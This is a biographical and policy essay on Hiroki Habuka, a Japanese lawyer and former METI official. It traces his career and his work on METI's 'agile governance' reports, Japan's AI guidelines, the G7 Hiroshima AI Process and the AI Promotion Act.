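# Hiroki Habuka: lawyer, METI official and AI governance researcher

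## Legal training and practice before METI

Hiroki Habuka (羽深宏樹) is a Japanese lawyer who worked on digital regulation at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). He has since written on AI governance at Kyoto University and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS credits him as a lead author of METI's reports on "agile governance", a model in which government, companies and others revise rules, company controls and technical safeguards in repeated cycles. In the national AI plan it adopted on 14 July 2026, Japan's cabinet promised to address AI's risks with "responsible agile governance". Habuka noted this a month later in slides for a government panel on the civil service, 羽深 (2026), *「責任あるアジャイル・ガバナンス」における国家公務員の役割*.

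Japan is reconsidering how much of its AI policy should be binding. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require businesses with AI above a certain capability to take safety measures, and would let the government issue orders that carry penalties. The current AI law provides only for investigation, guidance and advice, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

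A recruitment brochure from METI, the industry ministry, divides the ministry's work into industry and innovation, trade, and natural resources and energy (METI, 2022). Industry and innovation includes digital transformation, manufacturing and start-ups, so a lawyer who writes AI rules at METI works in a ministry whose broader work is helping companies grow. Habuka first started working there in 2018, ten years after his first law degree.

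Nearly every date in those ten years comes from Habuka's profile on the website of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, a large Tokyo law firm. Other biographies name the same schools and employers without dates. He probably supplied or approved all of these biographies, including the profile, as people usually do, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

### Qualifying as a lawyer

Habuka earned an LL.B. from the University of Tokyo in 2008 and a J.D. from its law school in 2010. Law is an undergraduate subject in Japan, but the degree doesn't qualify graduates to practise. Since 2004, aspiring lawyers have ordinarily gone on to a graduate law school, which takes two years for people who already know some law and three for others. Some candidates skip law school by passing a preliminary examination. Candidates must then pass the national bar examination and spend about a year at the Legal Training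 and Research Institute, where the Supreme Court trains future judges, prosecutors and attorneys together. Only then can they register with a local bar association and practise as attorneys.

The profile of a younger lawyer at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, another big Tokyo firm, illustrates the timing. This lawyer finished a J.D. at Kyoto University in March 2015, entered the institute that December, left it in December 2016 and joined the bar the same year. The longer law school course is for beginners such as Takashi Mitsutake, who spent most of his university years competing in judo. Mitsutake (2026) recounts in *My Past and Future as a Legal Professional* that he took this course at Chuo Law School, passed the bar examination and became a judge in January 2018. Habuka's two years between degrees match the shorter course.

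He joined the Japanese bar in 2012 and belongs to the Daini (Second) Tokyo Bar Association, one of three in the capital. Between his J.D. and his admission to the bar, the firm's profile lists only "with the World Trade Organization", for 2011. It gives no job title, department or length of stay, so he may have been an intern or a staff member. The profile also omits his year at the training institute, so the order of events is unclear. On the Kyoto graduate's timetable, someone who left law school in the spring of 2010 would have spent nearly all of 2011 in training. Either Habuka's time at the WTO was short or he trained a year later than he could have, and both are compatible with admission in 2012.

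The date he joined Mori Hamada & Matsumoto is also missing. A biography on an OECD site, from his METI years, lists his employers in the order WTO, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Financial Services Agency, McDermott Will & Emery. If that order is chronological, he joined Mori Hamada between 2011 and 2015, most likely after qualifying.

Two side roles from this period appear only in the firm's profile. From 2013 to 2016 he was deputy director-general of the Japan Association of Arbitrators, whose field is settling disputes outside the courts. In 2014 and 2015 he was an advisory lecturer at the University of Tokyo's law school, for students who, like Mitsutake at Chuo, had not studied law before.

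### The Financial Services Agency and how secondment works

In 2015 Habuka became a deputy director at the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japan's banks, insurers and securities markets. He worked in its Corporate Accounting and Disclosure Division, the office responsible for what listed companies must tell investors. The firm lists only the year he started. He had presumably left by the autumn of 2016, when an LL.M. awarded in 2017 would normally have started, which would mean he stayed between several months and 21 months.

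Habuka's role at the FSA looks like a secondment, a fixed-term posting in which a law firm's lawyer works inside another body and can then return. But Mori Hamada & Matsumoto uses the word "seconded" for both of his METI postings and not for the FSA one in the same list. The omission may be loose drafting, or it may reflect a different arrangement, such as direct employment by the agency for a fixed term. The 2018 METI entry implies that by that year he was still with the firm or had returned to it.

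Other lawyers' careers show more clearly how the arrangement works. Fumiyo Doi belonged to the firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu from October 2006 to October 2016, according to Atsumi & Sakai's *Fumiyo Doi*. During that time Doi spent two years at Sapporo Holdings, a drinks company, and then worked at the FSA from September 2014 to June 2016, all without leaving the firm. The closest match to Habuka is a lawyer who joined Anderson Mori & Tomotsune in January 2010. He worked in the FSA's markets division from July 2014 to June 2015, took an American LL.M., and went back to the FSA from September 2016 to June 2018 to supervise banks. He returned to the firm the next month and became a partner in 2021. Habuka also worked in government, spent a year at an American law school, and then went back to government.

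A lawyer on secondment works for a different employer for a couple of years, usually in the same area of law, while a career official stays at the ministry and changes subject every couple of years. For example, an engineer whose profile appears at RIETI, a research institute attached to METI, joined the ministry in 2007 and became a deputy director in 2011. Over the following years the engineer worked on chemicals, healthcare, trade promotion, South-west Asia and wind power, was posted to the embassy in Thailand, and earned a master's degree at Yale.

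Deputy director is also a less senior rank than the English title suggests. On the career ladder in METI's brochure, it has a junior and a senior grade, and is above section chief and below the director who runs a division. A lawyer from outside can start at this rank, which career officials reach by promotion.

Many FSA staff come from outside the agency. In an interview published in August 2025 by Takahiro Hattori (服部), an economist at the University of Tokyo, a senior FSA official said the agency had about 1,650 authorised staff, only about a third of whom had entered through civil service examinations for the agency or its predecessor. Mitsutake, the former judge, also worked on legislation there from April 2023.

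Lawyers seconded to government do substantive work. Keisuke Hatano helped draft the 2016 and 2017 Banking Act amendments and the detailed rules under them, and now advises clients on payments regulation, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune's *波多野 恵亮*. Shun Komiya's work at the FSA, described in Chambers' *About Shun Komiya*, included working on Japan's response to an international review of its money-laundering controls and answering questions about what the Banking Act means. Kaei Ro, from Habuka's firm, went to the communications ministry and played a central part in writing Japan's rules on cookies, according to IAPP's *Kaei Ro*.

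Such postings create a tension, since a lawyer who helps write a rule may later charge clients for advice on it. Ayano Iwama, a lawyer once seconded to METI, defends them in *“稼げるの？”から始めるルールメイキング* (岩間 2025), published in the magazine of Habuka's bar association. Iwama argues that while Japan was catching up with the West, officials gathered the knowledge needed for growth and companies followed, but that companies now have the knowledge ministries need. In Iwama's view, lawyers can bring it to ministries because they can put business practice into legal language and see where a draft rule would not work as intended. Iwama acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this work pays. The argument, which is Iwama's and not Habuka's, explains why a ministry would want someone with his background.

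### What the disclosure division was doing

The firm does not record what Habuka did at the FSA, but the head of his division wrote an annual review of its work in those years. The review for 2015, *ディスクロージャー・企業会計等をめぐる動向* (田原, 2016), describes the introduction of Japan's Corporate Governance Code, a set of principles on how boards should run companies and treat shareholders. An expert council, with the FSA and the Tokyo Stock Exchange as joint secretariat, settled the text in March. The exchanges then changed their listing rules, and the code took effect in June. The division also began reviewing disclosure rules and followed the slow spread of international accounting standards. The Toshiba accounting scandal, which came to light in February, renewed attention to false statements in company reports and to the auditors who miss them.

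The code lets companies depart from a principle if they explain why. It is a clear example of soft law, the guidelines and standards that steer conduct without being legally binding. Companies adopted it quickly. The FSA (金融庁, 2017) reported that by July 2016 about 80 per cent of listed companies were following more than 90 per cent of its 73 principles, and about 80 per cent of companies on the Tokyo exchange's First Section had at least two independent outside directors. In the first year, the provision companies most often explained not following was the one on evaluating how well the board works, but the share giving such explanations fell sharply in the second year.

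Habuka's profiles don't link this posting to his later theory of agile governance, though a connection is possible. The World Economic Forum's *Hiroki Habuka* describes agile governance as joining regulation to corporate governance and to the management of risk in technical systems. The code is a working example of corporate governance, and Habuka worked in the division responsible for it. But it is unclear whether he arrived before or after June 2015, and he may have spent his time on accounting standards or securities reports.

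### Stanford, Paris and New York

Habuka's early record contains more trade law than technology. In June 2016 he obtained a certificate in "WTO, International Trade and Development" from the Graduate Institute in Geneva. He then attended Stanford Law School on a Fulbright award, a US government scholarship for international exchange, and in 2017 received an LL.M., a one-year master's degree that American law schools offer mainly to lawyers from abroad. According to CSIS, his LL.M. was in international economic law, business and policy.

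Later in 2017 he worked at the Paris office of McDermott Will & Emery, an American firm. The profiles give as little detail about his role there as about his role at the WTO. Associates of large Tokyo firms commonly work at a foreign firm after an LL.M. The Kyoto graduate at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune did the same, spending a year in Düsseldorf after a degree at UCLA.

Habuka was admitted to the New York bar in 2019, two years after his LL.M. New York lets many foreign lawyers sit its bar examination once they hold an American LL.M., so his admission does not show that he practised there. His holding both licences is among the better attested facts about him. It appears in his biographies at the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and in the International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a 2021 event. The law firm is the only source for the years of admission, 2012 and 2019.

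### Practice areas, writing and technical certificates

Mori Hamada & Matsumoto lists his practice areas as regulatory work, corporate governance, and a combined area of information technology, life sciences and intellectual property. The list is a poor guide to his work as a young associate. The latest seminar on the profile is from May 2024, long after those years, and another version of the page, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto's *Hiroki Habuka*, lists him under the heading "Researcher". The profile mentions no cases, deals or clients from before 2018.

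The earliest publication named in the profiles of Habuka is METI's first *Governance Innovation* report (2020), on which the IBA credits him as a lead author. *Outline of Agile Governance*, a September 2021 editorial in the law journal *NBL*, introduces that report and its successor. Mori Hamada & Matsumoto lists the editorial in its records but leaves the author's name blank.

Habuka's technical certificates also date from after his move to METI. In March 2019 he passed the Japan Deep Learning Association's G Test, an exam for people who plan to use deep learning in their work rather than build it. Two months later he passed the Information Security Management Examination of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body. He earned a certificate for Stanford's online machine learning course on Coursera in March 2020 and a privacy qualification, Personal Information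 Protection Officer, that October.

The last and most demanding item is *Machine Learning with Python: From Linear Models to Deep Learning*, which he completed in May 2021. It is an online course from MITx, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's distance-learning programme, in which students write and train models themselves. Training even a small neural network gives a lawyer some sense of why its errors are hard to predict, which is useful when drafting rules for such systems, though the five entries don't make him an engineer. The firm's profile is the only source for all of them.

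None of the profiles gives a reason for Habuka's move from trade and disclosure to technology. He joined METI in 2018, before earning any of his technical credentials.

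## Work at METI on digital regulation, 2018 to 2022

Habuka joined METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau in 2018 as a deputy director, on secondment from Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. His biographies give two English names for the same division. Mori Hamada & Matsumoto uses "Information Economy Division", a literal translation of the Japanese name. The biography on the OECD site uses "Digital Economy Division", the ministry's own English name in its press release on the last of his reports, METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022).

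The firm lists a second secondment to the same division in 2021 and 2022, as deputy director for global digital governance. Its entry for 2018 has no end date, but he most likely stayed throughout and changed title, since METI's staff list for a July 2020 report includes him and he gave a talk as a METI official in February 2021. He had the new title by 30 June 2021 and still held it on 31 January 2022. He left for Kyoto University later that year, though his profiles don't give the month.

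In the 2020 staff list, Keita Nishiyama was director-general of the bureau, Yohei Matsuda was director of the division, and Habuka and Hokuto Osaka were the two deputy directors under Matsuda. Habuka held the same rank under his later, more senior-sounding title.

He worked on AI, privacy, data security and digital platforms. His CSIS biography credits him with leading several projects in these areas, and his OECD biography describes him as "in charge of establishing a new regulatory framework for digitalized society". In a Japanese ministry, the official in charge of a subject usually handles the work on it, while more senior officials decide the policy. Neither biography names a statute he drafted.

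### The three reports

METI credits a series of reports to him by name. In 2019 the ministry set up a Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0. "Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's term for a future in which digital systems and the physical world are integrated, for example when software directs traffic or approves loans. In an interview for Governance Matters' *Governance for Society 5.0*, Habuka said that reaching this future would take innovation in governance as well as in technology.

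Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group, and George Shishido, a law professor there, was vice chair. The members were mostly academics, company executives and practising lawyers, including Masakazu Masujima, a partner at Habuka's firm. METI officials and outside consultants served as the secretariat.

| Report | Published | Members | METI's credit for Habuka |
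|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance Innovation* | 13 July 2020 | 13 | Project Lead |
| *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* | 30 July 2021 | 24 | Lead Author |
| *Agile Governance Update* | 8 August 2022 | 37 | Lead Author |

METI had already released an early version of the first report at an OECD conference, according to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *I&J Referenced in Government of Japan Report on Governance Innovation* (2020). The network and METI then held a workshop in Tokyo in February 2020. Officials from three Japanese ministries, the European Union, Germany and Denmark attended, according to the network's *I&J and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry Organize Workshop* (2020).

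The first report, METI (2020), mostly explains why rule-making, monitoring and enforcement were each failing. It also proposes new roles for government, companies and citizens. In the second, METI (2021), the study group turned this into a repeating cycle that it called agile governance. The third, METI (2022), is a shorter guide for readers who had asked how the cycle works in practice, with more cases and a more detailed scheme of penalties. A contractor's study for METI describes it as the final report of the series.

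Habuka and his colleagues did not coin the term "agile governance". The 2021 report traces "agile" to software development, where teams build and test in short rounds because they expect requirements to change, and cites a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper called *Agile Governance*. The group contributed the two-loop cycle and applied it to companies, markets and public infrastructure as well as regulators. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Habuka, because a lead author in a secretariat would have written up other people's ideas along with his own. Other people also signed some parts. For example, Tatsuhiko Inatani, a professor at the Kyoto law school that Habuka later joined, signed the 2021 column on the rule of law.

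### Why the study group wanted a new model

The group defined governance broadly, as stakeholders' design and operation of technical, organisational and social systems to get the most benefit from innovation while keeping risks at a level they accept. This definition appears in the transcript of an October 2021 roundtable with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister (SayIt's *Roundtable talk in NBL magazine* (2021)). It covers privacy laws, company audit departments and encryption methods.

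In the older model, legislators write detailed duties for each industry, officials inspect periodically, and courts punish violations. The group thought this had worked while technology changed slowly, humans made all the decisions and business stayed within national borders. It gave three main reasons why the model no longer works.

- Technology outruns statute. The petrol car dates from 1886 and the first motor traffic law from 1909, a delay that societies could live with. Japan's 5G networks followed 4G by five years. In his preface to the 2020 report, Yanagawa added a local cause: Japanese lawmakers take a long time because they try to write laws without any mistakes.
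- Regulators know less than companies. Yanagawa conceded that this is nothing new, since international bank rules have long assumed it. But software now controls much of what companies do, and officials can neither see inside it easily nor be sure that rules written in ordinary language will control it.
- Fixed rules age, because the goals behind them move too. "Privacy" meant one thing when records were on paper, and means something else when a company can infer a customer's habits from location data.

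### The two loops

The cycle has six steps.

1. Analyse the conditions and risks, including markets, technology and existing rules.
2. Set goals, and balance the ones that conflict.
3. Design a system to meet them. "System" covers software, rules and organisation together.
4. Run the system, monitor it, and tell the people it affects about its goals, its risks and how to seek redress.
5. Evaluate the results against the goals. If they fall short, go back to step 3.
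6. Keep watching the outside conditions. If they have changed enough to put the goals in doubt, go back to step 2.

Steps 3 to 5 form the inner loop, which is close to the "plan, do, check, act" routine that factories use for quality control. The group added the outer loop, which runs through steps 1, 2 and 6. A company that runs only the inner loop can get better at meeting a goal that no longer makes sense.

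Agile software teams usually take between a week and a month for each round. The group expected governance to take longer. It thought constitutional values should change slowly, through long public deliberation, while the rules for a particular drone service could change fast.

The 2021 report's main example is an online marketplace. The company sets six goals: good matches between buyers and sellers, fair competition among sellers, fair terms between sellers and itself, privacy, protection of consumers from harm, and quick settlement of disputes. To meet them, it designs its ranking algorithm to be fair and publishes the main factors behind it, appoints a chief privacy officer, scans listings for illegal goods, and opens an online complaints desk.

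The group worked through the example only as far as the design, but its general account suggests how the rest would go. If complaints show that sellers can't tell why they have dropped in the rankings, the design has failed to meet the goal of fair terms, and in the inner loop the company keeps that goal but rewrites its explanation or changes the algorithm. Now suppose the marketplace grows until sellers have nowhere else to go. Clearer rankings won't help much, because a seller who dislikes the terms can't leave. The company then needs the outer loop, in which the goal changes from explaining the terms to giving sellers a real choice, perhaps by letting them take their data to a rival. A dominant platform is unlikely to start the outer loop unprompted because, as the group admitted, such companies have little incentive to fix the problem without legal sanctions or fatal damage to their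 reputation.

Japan's Digital Platform Transparency Act, in force since 2021, works roughly this way. Designated platforms must disclose their trading conditions, set up procedures for fair dealing and send the government a self-assessment. The METI minister reviews it, hears from sellers, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The platforms are then supposed to improve, and the government can revise its ordinances and guidelines based on what it has learned. Platform policy was one of Habuka's areas, but his biographies don't credit him with this act.

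### How it differs from self-regulation and soft law

At the roundtable, Habuka described government as a "facilitator" of rule-making and companies as "active designers of rules", according to SayIt. Under the reports' approach, statutes would set the minimum goals that every company must reach, and companies would choose how to reach them. Government would also decide which risks need more than minimum goals. The group accepted that detailed rules may still be right for nuclear power plants and other extreme hazards.

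The group also did not expect companies to behave well out of conviction. Under today's rules, liability depends mostly on whether a company broke a specific duty, so the safest course is to comply on paper and do nothing more. The group wanted strict liability instead, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was at fault. A maker of self-driving cars would then have a reason to estimate its accident costs, build them into the price, and spend money on safety wherever that costs less than the accidents.

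The 2022 report treats unforeseeable harm separately because strict liability for it might drive companies away from new technology altogether. After an accident from a foreseeable risk, the company would compensate the victims and hand over information. If the risk was unforeseeable, prosecutors would defer charges provided that the company cooperated with the investigation and promised improvements. A company that refused to cooperate would face heavy fines and could lose its certification. Insurance and public funds would help compensate victims.

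Soft law plays a smaller part in the model than its reputation suggests. Guidelines and standards help programmers apply broad statutory goals to their daily decisions, and they help small firms that can't afford to work out compliance alone. But the 2021 report acknowledges that guidelines, though quicker to revise than statutes, still can't keep up with technology. It adds that they can hold back innovation just as regulations do if companies come to treat them as binding.

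### Objections and replies

The model's most obvious weakness is that it depends on companies telling the truth about themselves. Participants raised this in February 2021, when Habuka presented the draft second report to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA). JDLA's *Report on the Session #9* (2021) records the problem of someone at the centre of a company covering up fraud. The reply was that sanctions and better protection for whistleblowers should make concealment riskier than disclosure. The published report sets out fines tied to turnover, large reductions for companies that find and report their own violations, and, in some fields, cash rewards for informants.

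This is a sensible answer, but every part of it needs legislation. Without that, the model relies on voluntary disclosure, and the group's own evidence on this is discouraging. In a METI survey on the "comply or explain" Corporate Governance Code, cited in the 2022 report, half of the responding companies said they preferred to comply as far as possible rather than explain, and 28 per cent said they complied only formally and had not yet carried out some measures in substance. The group proposes "comply and explain", under which companies must also explain what they do, but it is not clear why a company that complies only formally would explain any more honestly.

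Under the penalty scheme, a company that has an accident will want to call it unforeseeable, and the officials who judge that claim depend on the company for information. The 2021 report concedes that moral hazard and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, may appear in the early stages, but says the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm will get clearer as cases accumulate. That may be true of self-driving cars, which produce many similar accidents. It is less convincing for AI systems that change substantially every few months, because by the time there are enough cases, they may concern a product that no longer exists.

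When officials and companies settle matters through guidelines and negotiated enforcement, courts have less to review and the public has less to read, which also raises a concern about the rule of law. Inatani accepted in his column that soft law and cooperative enforcement would probably become the dominant tools. He argued that the rule of law could still serve its purpose of restraining arbitrary power if those who write the guidelines and the code are highly accountable and enforcement follows guaranteed procedures. Elsewhere in the report, the group asks authorities to publish their policies and the criteria they use in prosecuting and sentencing.

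The group also wanted citizens to take part as active evaluators, but admitted that individuals had little influence on government or companies at the time. It gave modest examples, such as the city of Kakogawa, which in 2020 became the first in Japan to adopt Decidim, an online tool for public consultation. The study group itself was not much of a model for citizen participation, since it nearly tripled in size but none of its three membership lists includes a consumer organisation or a trade union.

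### The 2021 AI governance guidelines

METI's best-known AI document from these years is the set of AI governance guidelines it issued on 9 July 2021. The guidelines appear to be the work of others, although Habuka worked on AI in the same bureau. According to Hitachi's company journal, Takuya Izumi, another METI official, led their preparation. At the February 2021 seminar, Habuka presented agile governance, while his colleague Hirofumi Sugano presented the interim report on AI governance that preceded the guidelines.

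Habuka contributed the framework for the guidelines. Izumi told a Hitachi forum in October 2021 that they use agile governance, and they follow its two loops. A company studies the technology, public attitudes and its own experience with AI, then sets goals and builds a management system to meet them. The central requirement is to check how far each AI system departs from those goals, and to involve people who did not build the system in the check. A gap, which Izumi called a prompt for improvement, is not by itself a reason to cancel the system. The guidelines set out 14 such actions, with invented examples of how a company might take them.

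They are not binding and have no equivalent of the penalties in Habuka's reports. Sugano's interim report had concluded that Japan did not need binding rules across all uses of AI for the time being. So for AI, the ministry adopted the cycle without the sanctions that were supposed to keep companies honest. At the same seminar, participants noted that AI vendors had failed to convince their clients that risk assessment was necessary, and the clients weren't asking for it.

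The framework outlasted his time at the ministry. METI revised the guidelines in January 2022, and in April 2024 it and the communications ministry issued broader AI guidelines for business. According to a METI official's slides, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), these draw on the earlier guidelines and are to be updated in the spirit of agile governance. In December 2021, the cabinet had also approved a digital plan with "agile governance" among its five principles. The plan's version was narrower, covering how the state regulates and leaving out most of what the study group had proposed for companies and markets.

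### The Agile 50

In 2020 Habuka was on the "Agile 50", a list of the 50 "most influential people revolutionising government". The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Agile Governance compiled it with Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. Starling's profile of Habuka and CSIS both mention the honour but not his links to the council. Mori Hamada & Matsumoto lists him as a council member in 2019 and 2020. METI also had close ties to the Forum. It had co-founded the Forum's technology centre in Japan in 2018, and Chizuru Suga, who headed the centre and observed the study group's work, was running Habuka's division by January 2022. His place on the Agile 50 is good evidence that people working on agile regulation knew and valued his work, but much weaker evidence that he had influence beyond that circle.

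## Research at Kyoto University and CSIS since 2022

Habuka left METI in 2022 for Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law. He is a project professor (*tokunin kyoju*), a rank that Japanese universities usually create for a fixed term and tie to a project, though his English biographies mostly say "research professor". According to his law firm's profile, he also joined CSIS in Washington in 2022. He has written there about Japan's AI policy for readers abroad.

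### The posts at Kyoto, Tokyo and Tsukuba

The slides for Habuka's talk at New York University, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* (2024), carry the name of the Center for Interdisciplinary Studies of Law and Policy at Kyoto University's law school. The university lists four research units at the centre, on AI, healthcare, the environment, and Japan's ageing population and low birth rate.

None of his profiles identifies the project his professorship belongs to. The most likely one is the centre's joint research with the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which began in 2022, the year he arrived. Kyoto University's *令和6年度共同研究調査報告書* (2025), the centre's annual report to the agency, names Habuka and Tatsuhiko Inatani as organisers of the project's four-day summer programme in July 2024. But the report doesn't specify who pays his salary, so the link is an inference.

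The project applies agile governance to large systems made up of smaller ones that different organisations run. The researchers started with an abstract model and in 2023 built a more concrete one around AI. In 2024 legal scholars and practitioners met monthly to work out how constitutional, civil, criminal and administrative law would have to change.

Inatani, who wrote the rule-of-law column in METI's 2021 report, is a criminal lawyer specialising in corporate crime and in deferred prosecution, which METI's 2022 report proposed for unforeseeable accidents. According to Kyoto University's record of Inatani's work, he and Habuka took part in published round tables from 2021 and spoke together at an agile governance symposium in April 2022. So Habuka was joining someone he already worked with on ideas they had developed for the ministry. The symposium has continued, and Kyoto University's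 *アジャイル・ガバナンス・シンポジウム2026を開催します* lists sessions in April 2026 on generative AI in compliance work, corporate crime, and British and Japanese law on self-driving cars, without naming speakers.

Mori Hamada & Matsumoto also lists three teaching posts. Habuka lectured at the University of Tokyo's public policy school from 2020 to 2023, starting while he was at METI. Since 2023 he has been a visiting associate professor at the university's law school and an adjunct lecturer in business sciences at the University of Tsukuba.

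Habuka wrote a book whose title the World Economic Forum gives as *Introduction to AI Governance: From Risk Management to Social Design*. The subtitle fits the map of the field in his New York slides. The map starts with the risks of AI, such as bias and hallucination, then covers how a company should manage its own systems, and ends with what he calls the governance of "AI society", which includes regulation, liability, remedies and international cooperation.

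### The CSIS post and the 2023 papers

CSIS describes Habuka as a non-resident fellow of its Wadhwani AI Center. Mori Hamada & Matsumoto calls him a "Senior Fellow", a title that in Washington usually suggests a full-time job. CSIS called him a "senior associate" when it announced an event with him in March 2025. This report uses CSIS's current title because CSIS made the appointment. In March 2026 his CSIS page listed four reports, a commentary and the event, the latest dated October 2025.

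The earliest report, *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*, appeared on 14 February 2023, three months before Japan hosted the G7 summit. Habuka (2023) separates regulation "on" AI, which manages its risks, from regulation "for" AI, which removes rules that prevent its use. Japan had no general law restricting AI, but a few statutes covered particular uses, including the Digital Platform Transparency Act and a law requiring high-speed algorithmic traders to register with the government and keep records.

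Legislators had been busier on the "for" side. From 2020 they allowed cars to drive themselves on public roads under certain conditions, and let certified card companies set credit limits with AI instead of a statutory formula based on income and family. Chemical and other plants with advanced safety technology could run for up to eight years without stopping for the annual inspection. The Copyright Act let developers train AI on copyrighted works. (Habuka has dated that amendment to 2016, 2017 and 2018 in different places. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in 2018.)

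In the same report he divided the G7 countries into two groups. France, Germany, Italy and Canada were moving towards comprehensive, binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the moment, the United States preferred sectoral rules and guidance. He argued that the groups differed less than they seemed to, since both wanted impact assessments and record-keeping and both left most of the detail to companies. Governments could therefore begin by sharing incidents and good practice, then agree on standards, and eventually reach interoperability, by which he means accepting each other's certificates and assessments.

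In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary published on 6 June 2023, after the G7 summit, Habuka observed that the G7 had not tried to harmonise its members' laws. Members had agreed that rules should be "risk-based", but they interpreted the term differently. The EU's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI into four risk tiers in advance, while the American standards institute, NIST, asked companies to weigh the likelihood and size of harm for each system. Habuka suspected that the shared meaning was little more than the old principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. He also noted that the G7 had backed technical standards without saying how they would connect to national law, so a company could meet an international standard and still face inconsistent rules.

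### The Hiroshima AI Process

The summit also led to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on shared rules for advanced AI. By December 2023, ministers had endorsed a package with four parts: an OECD study of the risks and opportunities, 12 guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses such systems, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. The code expands on 11 of the principles, and under it developers should test their systems throughout their life, report what the systems can and can't do, and share information about incidents.

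In *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published on 24 May 2024, Habuka and David U. Socol de la Osa, an assistant professor at Hitotsubashi University, assessed the package. They argued that a voluntary code can acquire legal force indirectly: companies can write it into contracts, courts can consult it when deciding who was at fault, and legislators can refer to it in statutes. They compared the package with policies in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that the overlap was already large.

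They also found the code too vague to be much use in practice. For example, it doesn't specify whether computing power, training data or something else makes a system "advanced". They wanted a shared glossary, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, and certification of high-risk systems. They suggested that the G7 discuss shifting the burden of proof so that victims could get compensation more easily.

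CSIS discloses that Microsoft funded the report. This is a reason for some caution about its strong support for a voluntary code, since the code addresses companies like Microsoft. However, certification and a shifted burden of proof would cost developers money. Habuka and his co-author also wrote a journal version, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, which Kyoto University lists as a result of its research with the IPA.

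In February 2025, the OECD launched a system for monitoring how companies apply the code. But in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, Matthew da Mota urged Canada to press for a stronger reporting framework so that the process could meet its objectives. Habuka and Socol de la Osa had asked for something similar a year earlier.

### From the "light touch" to the AI Promotion Act

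For a few months in 2024, Japan seemed likely to impose binding rules on developers of powerful AI models. In February, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law requiring these developers to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities. A Cabinet Office white paper also recommended regulation in May. Habuka had been unconvinced that regulation was needed. One of his New York slides from January 2024 lists "No strong reason to regulate AI" as part of the background to Japan's approach. But the May 2024 report described the party's proposal without objecting to it, and suggested the Hiroshima code as a guide for implementing it.

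The government then changed course. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published on 25 February, Habuka (2025) explains the interim report of a Cabinet Office study group that preferred existing laws and voluntary measures. He attributes the change to the difficulty of assessing the safety of advanced models, Donald Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's AI order, and the Liberal Democrats' loss of their majority in the Diet. The first reason concerns AI itself, but the other two were political circumstances that could change again.

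Habuka called the new policy "reasonable" but criticised how the government had made it. He wanted open discussion instead of the study group's closed meetings, and regular official guidance because start-ups often can't afford their own safety work. He warned that if the government handled information badly, companies that disclosed their problems would face criticism that uncooperative companies escaped.

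CSIS says that no direct sponsor contributed to this paper. However, Kyoto University submitted a CSIS paper on Japan's latest AI legislation to the IPA as a product of the university's joint research with the agency, and only this paper matches the date and subject. Both can be true, because CSIS was describing its own funding. Still, readers might want to know about the connection, since the paper judges Japanese government policy.

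At CSIS's event *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* on 21 March 2025, he told the centre's director, Gregory Allen, that Japan's AI policy had not changed dramatically since about 2016. He said it had always rested on promoting AI, regulating by sector, and involving many parties in updating soft law. He considered the 2024 proposals an exception, probably influenced by Europe and the United States. MoFo Tech's law firm note *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* also contrasts the 2025 strategy with the signs of early 2024.

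The AI bill was then before the Diet, and Habuka thought its fate might take until the end of the year to settle. It became law in May as the AI Promotion Act and took full effect on 1 September 2025. On 9 October, Habuka (2025), in *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, described the act as a cycle for the whole of society:

- **Plan.** A headquarters led by the prime minister drafts a national AI plan, and the cabinet adopts it.
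- **Do.** Government funds research, data centres and training. Businesses and citizens have duties to "endeavour", with no penalty for ignoring them.
- **Check.** Government studies how people use AI and investigates cases in which it has infringed someone's rights.
- **Act.** Government revises its laws, guidelines and plan, and gives companies guidance or advice.

The rest of the paper is about Japan's place between the United States and the EU. Habuka uses "pluralistic interoperability" to mean that countries keep their own values and legal systems but make their rules work together. He contrasts this with the American AI plan of July 2025, which he reads as an attempt to export the current administration's values along with its technology. He also contrasts Japan, where enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred, with the EU, where a provider of high-risk AI can face enforcement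 for skipping a required process.

He attributes part of the difference to culture. He suggests that Japanese people accept a more equal relationship between humans and AI, which would explain why Japan doesn't require human oversight of high-risk systems. This is hard to test, and a simpler explanation is that Japan has no general AI law with binding duties, and therefore no general duty of human oversight.

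Habuka's policy advice was stable from 2023 to 2025, but his argument for it changed. In 2023 he mainly argued that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. By 2025 he was also arguing that AI mostly enlarges risks the law already covers. His hopes for international cooperation also became more modest. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote about like-minded democracies building on common values. By October 2025, as the US and EU moved apart, he wanted rules that would work between countries with different values.

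### Can existing law do the job?

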